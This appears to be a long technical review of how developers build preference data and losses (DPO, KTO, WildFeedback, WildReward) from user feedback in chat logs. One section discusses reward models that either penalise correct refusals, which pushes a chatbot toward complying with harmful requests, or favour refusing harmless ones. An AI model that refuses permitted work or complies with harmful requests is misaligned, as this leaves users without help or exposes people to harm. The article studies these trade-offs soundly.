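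Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute that such feedback is too noisy to be useful. They asked models to revise 1,000 answers that real users had criticised, with and without showing them the criticism. Showing the criticism raised the share of revisions that resolved the complaint from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. A stronger Gemini model, acting as judge, still often preferred the revisions written without the criticism. Even when only the revision written with the criticism had resolved the complaint, the judge picked it 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 54% for Qwen's.

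A language model also judged whether each complaint had been resolved, and on the real conversations it agreed only weakly with a human annotator (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The evidence is stronger for answers into which the researchers had inserted known errors. On those, the kappa was 0.81, and the criticism raised Gemini's success rate from 86% to 96% and Qwen's from 43% to 78%.

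So complaints contain useful information that model judges can miss. Such misses don't fully explain the earlier training results, because GPT-4 judged both benchmarks and the complaints helped on one of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also revised answers without training any model on them. Training may be harder because many complaints are specific to one user. Their filter classified only 47.9% of the complaints as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a model shouldn't learn to give everyone a vegan recipe.

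### Mouse movements and gaze

People also react before they click or type anything. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and tracked their gaze by webcam as they read chatbot answers to 1,336 questions. On 695 side-by-side comparisons, a model given only the text predicted the worker's preference about 55% of the time, while one that used mouse and gaze data did so 64% of the time.

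The main clue was how much of an answer people read and for how long. Readers have to scroll through long answers, so the mouse follows their eyes, but they can leave it anywhere while reading short ones, which makes gaze more informative.

The 64% accuracy is probably too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons on which they later tested the model. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%. This is better than using text alone, but nearly four in ten predictions were still wrong.

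They then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO. GPT-4.1 mini scored the results out of ten, and the table gives the average gain over the same models before DPO.

| Source of preferences | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| Workers' stated choices | 0.11 |
| Predictions from text | 0.12 |
| Predictions from gaze, without the mouse | 0.11 |
| Predictions from mouse and gaze | 0.19 |
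| Predictions from the mouse, without gaze | 0.35 |

Oddly, predictions of the workers' choices trained better models than the choices themselves did. The researchers explain that each prediction has a degree of confidence, so training can give more weight to clear preferences. Adding gaze to the mouse data also made the predictions slightly more accurate but the trained models worse, perhaps because webcam gaze data is noisy. Human raters checked only 30 prompts for one of the eight models, and they compared the text predictions with the combined version, not with the mouse-only version that did best.

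The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and rate every answer, so they probably read more carefully than ordinary users. Outside a paid study, a long pause over an answer could mean that the user is interested, confused or doing something else. Mouse tracking is practical for a chat product because it needs no special equipment, but the researchers warn that this also makes it easy for companies to use without people's consent.

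## How is user feedback turned into preference pairs?

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, but a chat log usually contains only one. A thumbs down marks that answer as bad without supplying a better one. Two rated answers from different conversations can't form a pair either, because the normaliser Z(x) in the DPO derivation cancels only when both answers belong to the same prompt. A developer must therefore get a second answer to the same prompt or use a loss that accepts single answers.

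| Method | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side choice | The one the user picks | The other one | It interrupts the user |
| Regeneration | The new answer, if the user keeps it | The original | The user may only want variety |
| Edit | The user's edited version | The original | Few chat answers get edits |
| Complaint | A new answer written to meet the complaint | The answer that drew it | The user never sees the new answer |
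| Reaction model | The highest-scoring of several fresh answers | The lowest-scoring | The scores inherit the biases of the reactions |
| Loss for single answers | None needed | None needed | Nothing compares answers to the same prompt |

### Choices, regenerations and edits

Preference pairs are easier to collect for search engines than for chatbots because each query returns many results. *Lean Finder* (2025) describes a search service for theorems written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Users can vote individual results up or down, and the developers pair every upvoted result with every downvoted one for the same query, so three upvotes and four downvotes yield 12 pairs. Users also compare the results of two unnamed search models and choose A, B, "tie" or "both bad". GPT-4o turns these votes into pairs of single results, because a vote on a whole list doesn't show which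 results in it are good.

A chatbot can show a user two answers and offer the same four choices. DPO can't train on a tie or a "both bad" vote, but a loss that accepts single answers can use "both bad" as two bad examples.

When a user regenerates an answer, the developer gets a second answer to the same prompt without asking the user an extra question. If the user copies the new answer or builds on it, the developer can treat it as chosen and the original as rejected. Without such a sign, the developer would be assuming that the user prefers the later answer, which is unreliable when someone asks for a second poem to compare with the first.

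An edit is more informative because the user supplies the better answer. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to learn from edits. SFT trains the model to imitate the edited text, which works well if users fix every fault. If they fix only the worst one, the model also learns the remaining faults, whereas with DPO it can still learn how the edit improved the original response.

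They tested this with simulated users. A language model with a hidden list of preferences edited 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails, either thoroughly or by fixing only some of the faults. The table shows how much a thorough editor still had to change after training, relative to the answer's length, so lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
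|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

DPO helped with emails no matter how thorough the edits were, but on summaries with thorough edits it did worse than no training. The models trained with DPO, with or without the SFT term, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the team had to trim the repetition before scoring. Likelihood displacement may have contributed, since an edited answer often stays close in meaning to the original. That would also explain why the SFT term helped so much with summaries, though not why it made emails worse after partial edits.

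Real edits may be less consistent than simulated ones. At T-Tech, where human operators corrected the model's proposed actions, DPO on the corrections lowered accuracy, while SFT on a mixture of corrections and ordinary examples raised it. On this evidence, SFT or a combined loss is a safer starting point than DPO alone for a developer with a log of edits.

### WildFeedback: a better answer from a complaint

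*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) built preference pairs from WildChat, the public collection of conversations with GPT models, starting with 148,715 multi-turn conversations. GPT-4o checked each user message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. About 12.8% of the conversations contained at least one sign, with 13,582 dissatisfied conversations and 5,447 satisfied ones. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators fairly well on satisfaction (a kappa of 0.69) and less well on dissatisfaction (0.50). Both scores were similar to the agreement between people.

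GPT-4o then summarised what the user wanted, for example "concise and direct answers". The conversation up to the criticised answer became the prompt, and the criticised answer became the rejected one. GPT-4o wrote the chosen answer to the same prompt, with the summary as an instruction and a reminder that the response should be safe. This produced 20,281 pairs.

In a second version of the dataset, which is closer to on-policy, the model to be trained wrote both answers, one with the summary of the user's wishes and one without it. Small models often ignored the summary, and only about half of the answers they wrote with it suited the user better than those written without it, compared with over 70% of GPT-4o's. The team therefore had GPT-4o discard the pairs in which the answer written with the summary was not better, which left 9,194 to 11,509 pairs, depending on the model.

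They trained three small chat models with SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO on the pairs. For comparison, they generated new answers to prompts from UltraFeedback, a popular dataset whose preferences come from GPT-4 rather than users, and repeated the training with those. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Before | UltraFeedback, GPT-4o's answers | WildFeedback, GPT-4o's answers | UltraFeedback, own answers | WildFeedback, own answers |
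|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 32.5% | 34.9% | 27.2% | 29.0% |
| Llama 3 | 22.9% | 32.2% | 34.2% | 28.8% | 30.1% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 40.6% | 39.4% | 38.3% | 42.6% |

Most of the gain also appears with UltraFeedback, so that part doesn't depend on user feedback. WildFeedback's results range from 4.3 points better than UltraFeedback's to 1.2 points worse. Any advantage could come from more realistic prompts, because the experiment had no model trained on the same WildChat prompts with new answers written without the complaint. Liu and colleagues ran such a comparison and found that using the complaint helped on short questions but hurt on complex ones.

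On 540 held-out WildChat prompts, GPT-4o preferred the Llama model trained on WildFeedback to the one trained on UltraFeedback by 45.5% to 38.8%. The WildFeedback model's win rate rose to 50.8% when GPT-4o was also given the summary of the user's preferences. However, GPT-4o had written those summaries and the chosen answers, so it was partly evaluating its own work, and the original users did not rate any of the new answers.

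### WildReward: a scorer from follow-up messages

A reward model trained on users' reactions can score answers to any prompt, including new answers generated during online DPO, whereas a written pair trains the chat model on one prompt. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained such a reward model on a larger release of WildChat.

They first examined 10,000 follow-up messages. An open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, classified 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and only 1% as positive. When the researchers read a sample, about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. The rest were relevant follow-up questions, which might be a sign of interest. They then built the dataset in five steps:

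1. They kept English and Chinese conversations and removed very long ones, trivial questions, and requests that needed images, tools or missing documents.
2. gpt-oss-120b sorted each follow-up into one of five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and clear satisfaction. When the evidence was weak, it was supposed to choose neutral.
3. To recover hidden positives, they relabelled a neutral message as positive if a similar message within two turns was positive. This added about 12,310 examples and increased the positive ones by 29%.
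4. They looked for complaints about refusals that had been correct, and fixed about 572 labels.
5. They dropped the remaining neutral messages, leaving about 186,000 examples.

The third step is based on the assumption that a user who praises one answer probably also liked the neighbouring answers on the same topic. The researchers checked 20 cases, and 18 of them supported this. That is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

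The second step raises a bigger doubt, because the instructions for gpt-oss-120b let it assess the quality of the answer when the user's message was unclear. It could then label a good answer as positive engagement and a poor one as a rejection, so some of the "user feedback" may be the classifier's assessment of the answer rather than the user's. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, but the 29% increase implies that about 55,000 of the 186,000 examples ended up positive, far more than would be expected when only 1% of messages contained explicit praise.

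Because the labels are ordered, the reward model learns the probabilities that an answer deserves more than 1, more than 2 and more than 3 on a four-point scale. The answer's score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 2.7.

The eight-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on a test designed to detect reward models that are misled by style and length, beating all eight conventional reward models, the best of which scored 62.8%. On an older and broader benchmark, it beat only one of them. Reward models also did better when the same number of examples came from ten times as many users, so a developer should avoid filling a training set with examples from a few heavy users.

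Peng and colleagues then used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 55.7 | 58.1 |
| Offline DPO with WildReward | 33.8 | 55.4 | 58.6 |
| Online DPO with a conventional reward model | 37.9 | 57.7 | 60.4 |
| Online DPO with WildReward | 41.3 | 63.5 | 62.6 |

Offline DPO gained almost nothing from the same scorer, which fits earlier comparisons of offline and online training. It also chose its pairs from four answers per prompt rather than eight, so weaker pairs may explain part of the difference. The result suggests that user feedback can train a competitive scorer, but GPT-4o mini judged both chat benchmarks and no users tried the trained model.

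### KTO: learning from single answers

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, avoid the need for a second answer by changing the loss. Each training example has one answer and a label, good or bad. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point. With r for log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which is DPO's implicit reward before multiplying by β, the loss is

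good answer: λ_D · (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))

bad answer: λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r)))

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad examples count, respectively. The reference point, z₀, is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which measures how far the policy has moved overall. Sampling enough answers to calculate it would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues match each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, average r over these mismatched examples, and replace a negative average with zero.

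Suppose β is 0.1 and both weights are 1. Before training, r and z₀ are zero, so every example has a loss of 0.5. If training raises the log-probability of a good answer by 10, its loss falls to 0.27, but if z₀ has also risen to 10, the loss is still 0.5. Roughly, the policy has to learn what makes this answer good, because a change that affects all answers alike doesn't lower the loss. This is only approximate because training treats z₀ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the loss doesn't directly push the divergence down. The reference point still seems to help, since removing it lowered one model's score on school maths from 53.5% to 49.5%.

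DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the implicit reward ranks most wrongly, whereas KTO's gradient is strongest when r is near z₀ and shrinks as r moves away in either direction. With β at 0.1, a good answer whose r is 50 below z₀ gets less than 3% of the maximum weight. The low weight limits the damage from wrong labels, but KTO may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

In the original experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The researchers split each preference pair into one good and one bad example for KTO. On school maths, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO, and still reached 50.0% when KTO used only one answer per prompt. On open-ended requests, another model's win rate was 60.0% with DPO and 63.1% with KTO using one answer per prompt. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 3.6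 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

*MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to models that refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing one token at a time. *SLIME* (2026) still describes KTO as matching or exceeding methods that need preference pairs.

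KTO can handle very unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting the examples so that the good ones count for 1 to 1.5 times as much in total as the bad ones. WildChat has 17 complaints for every message of praise, so each good example would get 17 to 25 times the weight of a bad one. A developer who does this should check the praise carefully, since some users praise a model for complying with requests it should have refused.

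The labels in these experiments came from preference datasets, so the results don't show how well KTO works when users react to some kinds of conversation far more often than to others. DPO cancels out anything that affects both answers to a prompt equally, because it compares them, but KTO doesn't make this comparison.

### Silence is not disapproval

Suppose 80% of a chatbot's answers are good in each of two topics. Users react positively to 5% of the good answers in the first topic and 0.5% in the second, and never react to bad answers. So 4% of all answers in the first topic get a positive reaction, compared with 0.4% in the second. If the developer labels every answer without a reaction as bad, a reward model can predict the labels better by recognising the topic, because answers in the first topic are ten times as likely to have a positive label. It learns nothing about quality from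 that difference, since the answers are equally good in both topics.

Answers that get no reaction are nearly as good as the rest. In the first topic, 76 of every 96 of them (79%) are good, and in the second, 79.9% are.

Meta's model for predicting Love reactions used this kind of labelling. Han and colleagues over-sampled the Love reactions, but that can't remove a difference between topics, because it multiplies the reactions in each topic by the same factor.

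If scores are higher for one topic than another regardless of answer quality, the ranking of several answers to one prompt doesn't change. The bias does harm when the developer compares scores across prompts. For instance, if the developer kept only answers above a fixed score, the less favoured topic would largely disappear from the training data. With KTO, good answers on that topic would be treated as bad examples, and training would make them less likely.

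The method that Wang and colleagues published in March 2026 tries to correct for this by dividing the answers into four groups:

- the user liked the answer and was inclined to react
- the user liked it but was not inclined to react
- the user disliked it but would have reacted to a good answer
- the user disliked it and would not have reacted anyway

Only the first group produces a reaction. For each silent answer, the method uses its predictions of liking and reacting to calculate the probability of each of the other three groups. With the true values for the first topic, a silent answer has a 79% chance of being liked, so the method trains the reward model on a label that is 79% good and 21% bad, instead of wholly bad. It then updates both predictions and repeats.

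On three public datasets with simulated reactions, this method worked better than treating silence as disapproval. It raised the share of variation in true preferences that the reward model explained from 12% to 31%, from 15% to 52% and from 55% to 79%. On the last dataset, correcting only for silent approval reached 68% and correcting only for unequal chances of reacting reached 65%, so both corrections contributed.

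The simulation is a weak test of the topic problem, though. According to Wang and colleagues' description, the chance of a reaction depended on how good the answer was, not on its topic. In real logs, a low reaction rate could mean that users disliked the answers or that they had no reason to react. A developer can tell these apart by paying people to rate a random sample of the answers that got no reaction. A few hundred ratings per topic would show whether the correction is roughly right.

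WildFeedback and WildReward drop most conversations without clear feedback, which avoids treating silence as disapproval. The remaining data over-represents people who complain, as Shi, Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A model trained on it may learn a lot about satisfying them but little about which habits the quieter majority wants it to keep.

### Complaints about refusals

Users often object when a chatbot refuses a harmful request, even if the refusal is correct. A pipeline that treats every complaint as a sign of a bad response will train the model to comply with such requests. WildReward's fix for this affected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the dataset, but had a large effect on the four-billion-parameter reward model.

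| Labels on correct refusals | Prefers a refusal to a harmful request | Prefers a helpful answer to a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Not fixed | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Peng and colleagues emphasise the improvement in the first column and do not discuss the loss in the second. The corrected model scores the refusal higher for 28% of harmless requests, so a chatbot trained on its scores could be annoyingly cautious. If both errors were equally bad, the fix would reduce total errors only when more than about 29% of such requests were harmful. Helping with a dangerous request is usually the worse error, so the fix may still be right, but a developer should measure both kinds of error. None of the six benchmarks for the trained Llama model tested refusals, so the fix's effect on how often it refuses is unknown.

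When Meta filtered unsafe conversations out of its Love model's training data, the model's bias against proper refusals largely remained. The bias probably came from the near absence of refusals that users liked, even in filtered data, rather than from a few wrong labels.

The team then kept the unfiltered data and relied on a separate safety reward, trained on expert annotators' judgements. During reinforcement learning, safety had a weight of 0.3 and helpfulness 0.7, while the Love score had a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions. With a separate reward, the developer can at least see the conflict between pleasing users and keeping answers safe, and adjust the balance. This is harder when a single label represents both.

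Meta's character team addressed the opposite error by asking annotators directly whether a reply was a false refusal, meaning a refusal of an acceptable request. The false refusal rate on prompts from user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5% across the fifteen versions, although it rose in some versions. Annotators answer this question separately from which reply is more engaging, so their dislike of refusals doesn't decide whether a refusal counts as false.

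### Choosing conversations and protecting users

A developer can also use real conversations without depending on which users react, as the character team's pipeline does. After filtering for privacy and safety, Nie and colleagues convert each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning, group similar vectors and discard near-duplicates.

Removing duplicates changes the mix of traffic, because a request that thousands of people make may appear only a few times afterwards. The team therefore samples by category in the last stage of selection, to match either the original traffic or a target it has set. At least 10% of the sample must be opening turns, since first impressions matter, and no character can exceed the 3% limit. The team also controls for language, region, conversation length and what the user is trying to do.

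Annotators then compare alternative replies or rewrite poor ones. The alternatives come from a pool of models or from a model given instructions for improving a reply. Most of Meta's preference pairs thus combine users' conversations with annotators' judgements. Meta chooses which conversations to label, so topics that users rarely react to are not at a disadvantage. However, annotators may prefer different replies than users do.

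All these methods need access to private conversations, and pairs built from complaints need a large part of each conversation. The average prompt in WildFeedback is 929 tokens long, compared with 159 in UltraFeedback, because it includes the earlier turns. WildChat's users agreed to share their logs, but people named in emails they pasted in did not. Peng and colleagues write only that they believe the collection is properly anonymised. Meta checks for identifying details before annotators see a conversation, which is the right order because a filter run just before training wouldn't stop annotators from seeing those details.

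## Which preference pairs should be dropped or given less weight?

The best pairs to drop from DPO training are those whose two answers are about equally good and those in which length or formatting predicts the winner. Random label errors do less harm than one might expect if there is plenty of data, and a change to the loss can correct for them if the developer knows roughly how common they are. None of these measures corrects a bias that voters share, and some make it worse.

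### How many people should label each pair?

In Meta's experiment with three annotators per pair, a reward model learned about as much from one randomly chosen label per pair as from only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed. Nie and colleagues also trained a version on all three labels, including contradictory ones, and repeated the comparison with a second type of reward model, which takes both replies as input and picks one. The table shows how often each model picked the preferred reply.

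| Training labels | Scores each reply: single test labels | Scores each reply: unanimous test labels | Compares replies: single test labels | Compares replies: unanimous test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All three labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

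Most of the improvement disappears when the model is tested against one label per pair, because annotators disagree on many pairs. Suppose two of three annotators prefer reply A and the third prefers reply B. Switching from B to A raises the model's chance of matching a randomly drawn label from one third to two thirds. If training makes the model side with the majority on 12 more of every 100 such pairs, its measured accuracy on them rises by only 4 points.

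A developer with a fixed budget should therefore buy one label each for many training pairs and several labels each for a small test set. A test set limited to pairs on which every labeller agreed leaves out the close calls, so it can't be used to measure how well a model handles them. Nie and colleagues studied how engaging a reply is, which is a matter of taste, and they warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. They tested reward models and not DPO, but the two train with the same form of loss, so the result probably carries over.

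### Length, emojis and stock phrases

DPO can greatly exaggerate a small difference in style between the chosen and rejected answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train a small Llama model on pairs in which the chosen answer had three bold headings and the rejected one had two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings per answer to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. SFT on the three-heading answers instead lowered the average to 4.4. DPO overshot because its loss rewards moving in the direction of the difference but sets no target for how far to go. When DPO was run on pairs in which both answers had three headings, the average barely changed.

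At Meta, Nie and colleagues first discard pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis. They also compare how often style features, such as emojis or phrases like "I feel like", appear in chosen and rejected replies. This can catch patterns the filter misses, such as chosen replies that are nearly always a few words longer. The team runs the same check on the replies that rejection sampling accepts and rejects, and on the model's output after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, to find out which stage introduced a pattern. Emoji use still jumped in versions 11 and 12, and Meta had to change its annotation guidelines and data mix to reduce it. Nie and colleagues don't report comparing models trained with and without these checks.

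A simple score shows how much a feature gives away. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, ask how often someone could guess the chosen answer from that feature alone, tossing a coin if both answers have it or neither does. If the answers are written independently, the accuracy is

1/2 + |share of chosen answers with the feature − share of rejected answers with it| / 2

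If 80% of the chosen answers and 30% of the rejected ones contain a bulleted list, guessing that answers with a list were chosen and those without were rejected is right 75% of the time. A developer should calculate this accuracy separately for each topic. Lists might be more common in chosen answers about maths and in rejected answers about coding. The overall accuracy could then be 50%, which looks harmless, even though the model can exploit the difference in both topics.

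Several weak formatting clues can also together predict which answer was chosen. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 11 formatting features, excluding length, of answers to school maths problems. It ranked a chosen answer above a rejected one 83% of the time in one dataset and every time in another.

A high score is a reason to look at the pairs, but it doesn't prove they are flawed. If users keep shortening a chatbot's answers, the chosen answers will be shorter, and the model should learn to write shorter answers. Someone has to decide which differences between chosen and rejected answers matter to users and which are accidents of how the pairs were made.

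### Does dropping difficult pairs help?

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, call a pair difficult if models trained on other pairs have a high loss on it. They split the dataset at random into halves, ran DPO on each half and measured each model's loss on the half it had not seen. They did this three times and averaged the three losses for each pair. The six runs on half the data use as much compute as three ordinary runs, which is a lot for a filter.

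Training only on the easier half of UltraFeedback raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1% for a Mistral model and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. Larger models could use more difficult pairs. On another dataset, the best share of pairs to keep was 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity and are not necessarily mislabelled. Reversing the labels of the most difficult 40% did not help, but this only makes it unlikely that most of those labels were wrong. If a third were wrong, reversing them all would leave two thirds wrong. Their other test is more convincing, because correcting only the labels that a separate reward model disputed raised the win rates by less than a point. They chose the 50% cut-off using AlpacaEval 2's questions, with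 a different judge, so the gains on that benchmark may be somewhat too high. Both models also improved on Arena-Hard, by about 7 to 8 points.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure a pair's difficulty by the gap between a language model's ratings of its two answers. DPO worked worse on 5,000 small-gap pairs than on 5,000 large-gap pairs. Their method still uses the small-gap pairs. It runs DPO on the other pairs first, then uses SFT to train the model to imitate the chosen answers from the small-gap ones. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

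| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral 7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 5.1% | 19.5% |
| DPO on the pairs that Gao and colleagues' method keeps | 8.9% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| DPO, then SFT on the close pairs | 14.4% | 7.7% | 29.5% |

In these tests, dropping the difficult pairs did not help. The 3.3% probably reflects a failed training run, but in the first column, selection nearly doubled the uncorrected win rate, from 16.8% to 30.4%, while the length-corrected rate fell slightly. This judge's scores therefore suggest that the selected pairs mainly taught the model to write longer answers, a tendency Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Pang and colleagues' own method has a weakness too, since it lowered Llama-3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard from 20.4% to 16.6%.

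Both papers found that DPO on difficult pairs does harm, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Because SFT ignores the rejected answer, Pang and colleagues show that the chosen answers in close pairs can be worth imitating, not that the preferences are worth learning. This holds only for a small share of the data. Their best result used SFT on 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs. When they moved 18,653 pairs from DPO to SFT, Llama-3-8B's score fell to 6.5%, below that of plain DPO.

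Labels on close pairs are unreliable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.2 means that judges pick the better answer only 55% of the time, which is little better than a coin toss, yet DPO trains on each label as if it were certain. A less drastic option than dropping the pair is to train on the 55% probability itself, as DP3O does with its graded labels. Filtering out pairs with similar ratings won't reliably catch the near-identical answers that cause likelihood displacement, because two answers with similar ratings can still be very different texts.

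### The chosen answer or the difference?

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 3, an open eight-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, and used a reward model to rank five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. When the best answer was always chosen, the AlpacaEval 2 score stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% as the rejected answer varied from the second best to the worst. When the worst answer was always rejected, improving the chosen answer raised the score from 25.8% to 36.5%.

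Improving the chosen answer also widens the gap between it and the rejected answer, so the effect of each change was tested separately. Better chosen answers with about the same gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while a wider gap with the same chosen answers added only 0.8 to 1.4.

Geng and colleagues reached a nearly opposite conclusion from the same starting model. They took every chosen answer from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, which was about as capable as the model in training, and every rejected answer from one with 1.5 billion. DPO on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. DPO on Tülu 3's own preference data, which came from much larger models and cost about $10,000 to label with GPT-4o, raised the average to 63.0. Many of Olmo 3's pairs were made with Geng and colleagues' method, which is called delta learning.

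DPO can improve a model even when training it to imitate the chosen answers makes it worse. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs written by weaker models. SFT on the chosen answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO raised it slightly, to 64.5.

A formula that Pan and colleagues derive helps to explain both results. If the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are drawn independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

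π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · (frequency of y among chosen answers / frequency of y among rejected answers)^(1/β)

An answer gains probability if it is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones, even if both groups are mediocre. With β at 0.1, an answer that is 1.5 times as common among the chosen ones becomes about 58 times as likely relative to one that is equally common in both groups. But an answer that never appears among the chosen ones gets no such boost, which is why their quality matters. (A neural network can also generalise to answers outside the data, as the model with 81 headings did.)

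Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Let a measure how closely a model's parameters point in the right direction, with 1 being perfect. The useful signal from two teachers is then

(a of the better teacher − a of the worse teacher) · (1 − a² of the student)

The student can learn from two teachers that are both worse than itself, provided the teachers' errors don't outweigh this signal. But the second factor shrinks as the student improves, from 0.75 when the student's a is 0.5 to 0.19 when it is 0.9.

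The two sets of experiments also covered different ranges of the rating gap between chosen and rejected answers. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap widened to about 0.55, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers helped little once they were as good as those of the model being trained, but when they came from a much weaker model, the gain was only 2.1 points instead of 6.2. Pan and colleagues' gaps may all have been wide enough that differences between them would probably matter little. This is hard to check because they used a different rating scale.

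The measured effect of answer quality also depends on the test. Pan and colleagues found large effects on AlpacaEval 2, which measures chat, but improving the chosen answers from low to best quality raised the score on school maths by only 1.1 points. Most of Geng and colleagues' 11 benchmarks test knowledge, maths, coding and reasoning. On AlpacaEval 2, their three weak datasets gave scores from 15.8% to 36.1%. For a chat product, the quality of the chosen answers therefore deserves more attention than the 11-benchmark average suggests.

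### The limits of using two models

Always taking the chosen answer from one model and the rejected answer from another is risky. Curci and colleagues started with a preference dataset for a small OLMo 2 model, with answers written by many models and ranked by a judge model. They then made versions with the same prompts but with answers from a single pair of models, always preferring the larger model's answer. Training on the original data raised the small model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average.

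During training, however, the models ranked the single-pair data about 27 percentage points more accurately than the original data. Curci and colleagues conclude that the models were learning to recognise the writer. In one dataset, the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the original.

Having nine models write the responses, still without a judge, raised the average gain from 0.8 to 2.0 points for one trained model and from 0.6 to 1.5 for another. It helped a third slightly and a fourth not at all. The results remained well below those from the judged data. The style explanation is plausible but unproven, because nobody removed the style differences and repeated the training.

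It is unclear why Geng and colleagues' single pairs worked so much better. They trained models with seven and eight billion parameters, while most of Curci and colleagues' models were smaller. In several of Curci and colleagues' pairs, both answers also came from models much stronger than the one being trained. Geng and colleagues had already found that pairs of answers from Qwen models with 72 and 32 billion parameters made their model worse.

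For the chat version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues combined delta learning with pairs that a GPT model had judged. For these judged pairs, they always included weaker models' answers among the candidates and used the worst candidate as the rejected answer. They found that the larger model in a delta-learning pair tends to write longer answers, so they had to control for length.

Pairs built from user complaints can have the same weakness as Curci and colleagues' data. If the logged answer is always rejected and one stronger model writes every replacement, DPO may train the chat model to copy the stronger model's formatting instead of doing what users asked for. Using several models to write the replacements, and running the style check on the result, would reduce this risk.

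### Losses that allow for wrong labels

A developer can also keep every pair and change the loss. Let u be the DPO margin and e the flip rate, the share of labels that are wrong at random. Plain DPO's loss is −log σ(u), which always favours a larger margin. Conservative DPO assumes that each label may be wrong:

−(1 − e) log σ(u) − e log σ(−u)

This loss is lowest when σ(u) = 1 − e, or u = log((1 − e) / e). When e is 0.2, u is log 4, or about 1.39. The loss rises again beyond this point, so a single wrong label can't push the margin up forever. But the loss also shrinks the margin for correct labels.

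Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead of adding it, and rescale the result:

(−(1 − e) log σ(u) + e log σ(−u)) / (1 − 2e)

On average, this equals the loss that DPO would have with correct labels. Write A for the loss with the correct label, −log σ(u), and B for the loss with the label reversed, −log σ(−u). With e at 0.2:

- 80% of the time the label is right, and the loss is (0.8A − 0.2B) / 0.6.
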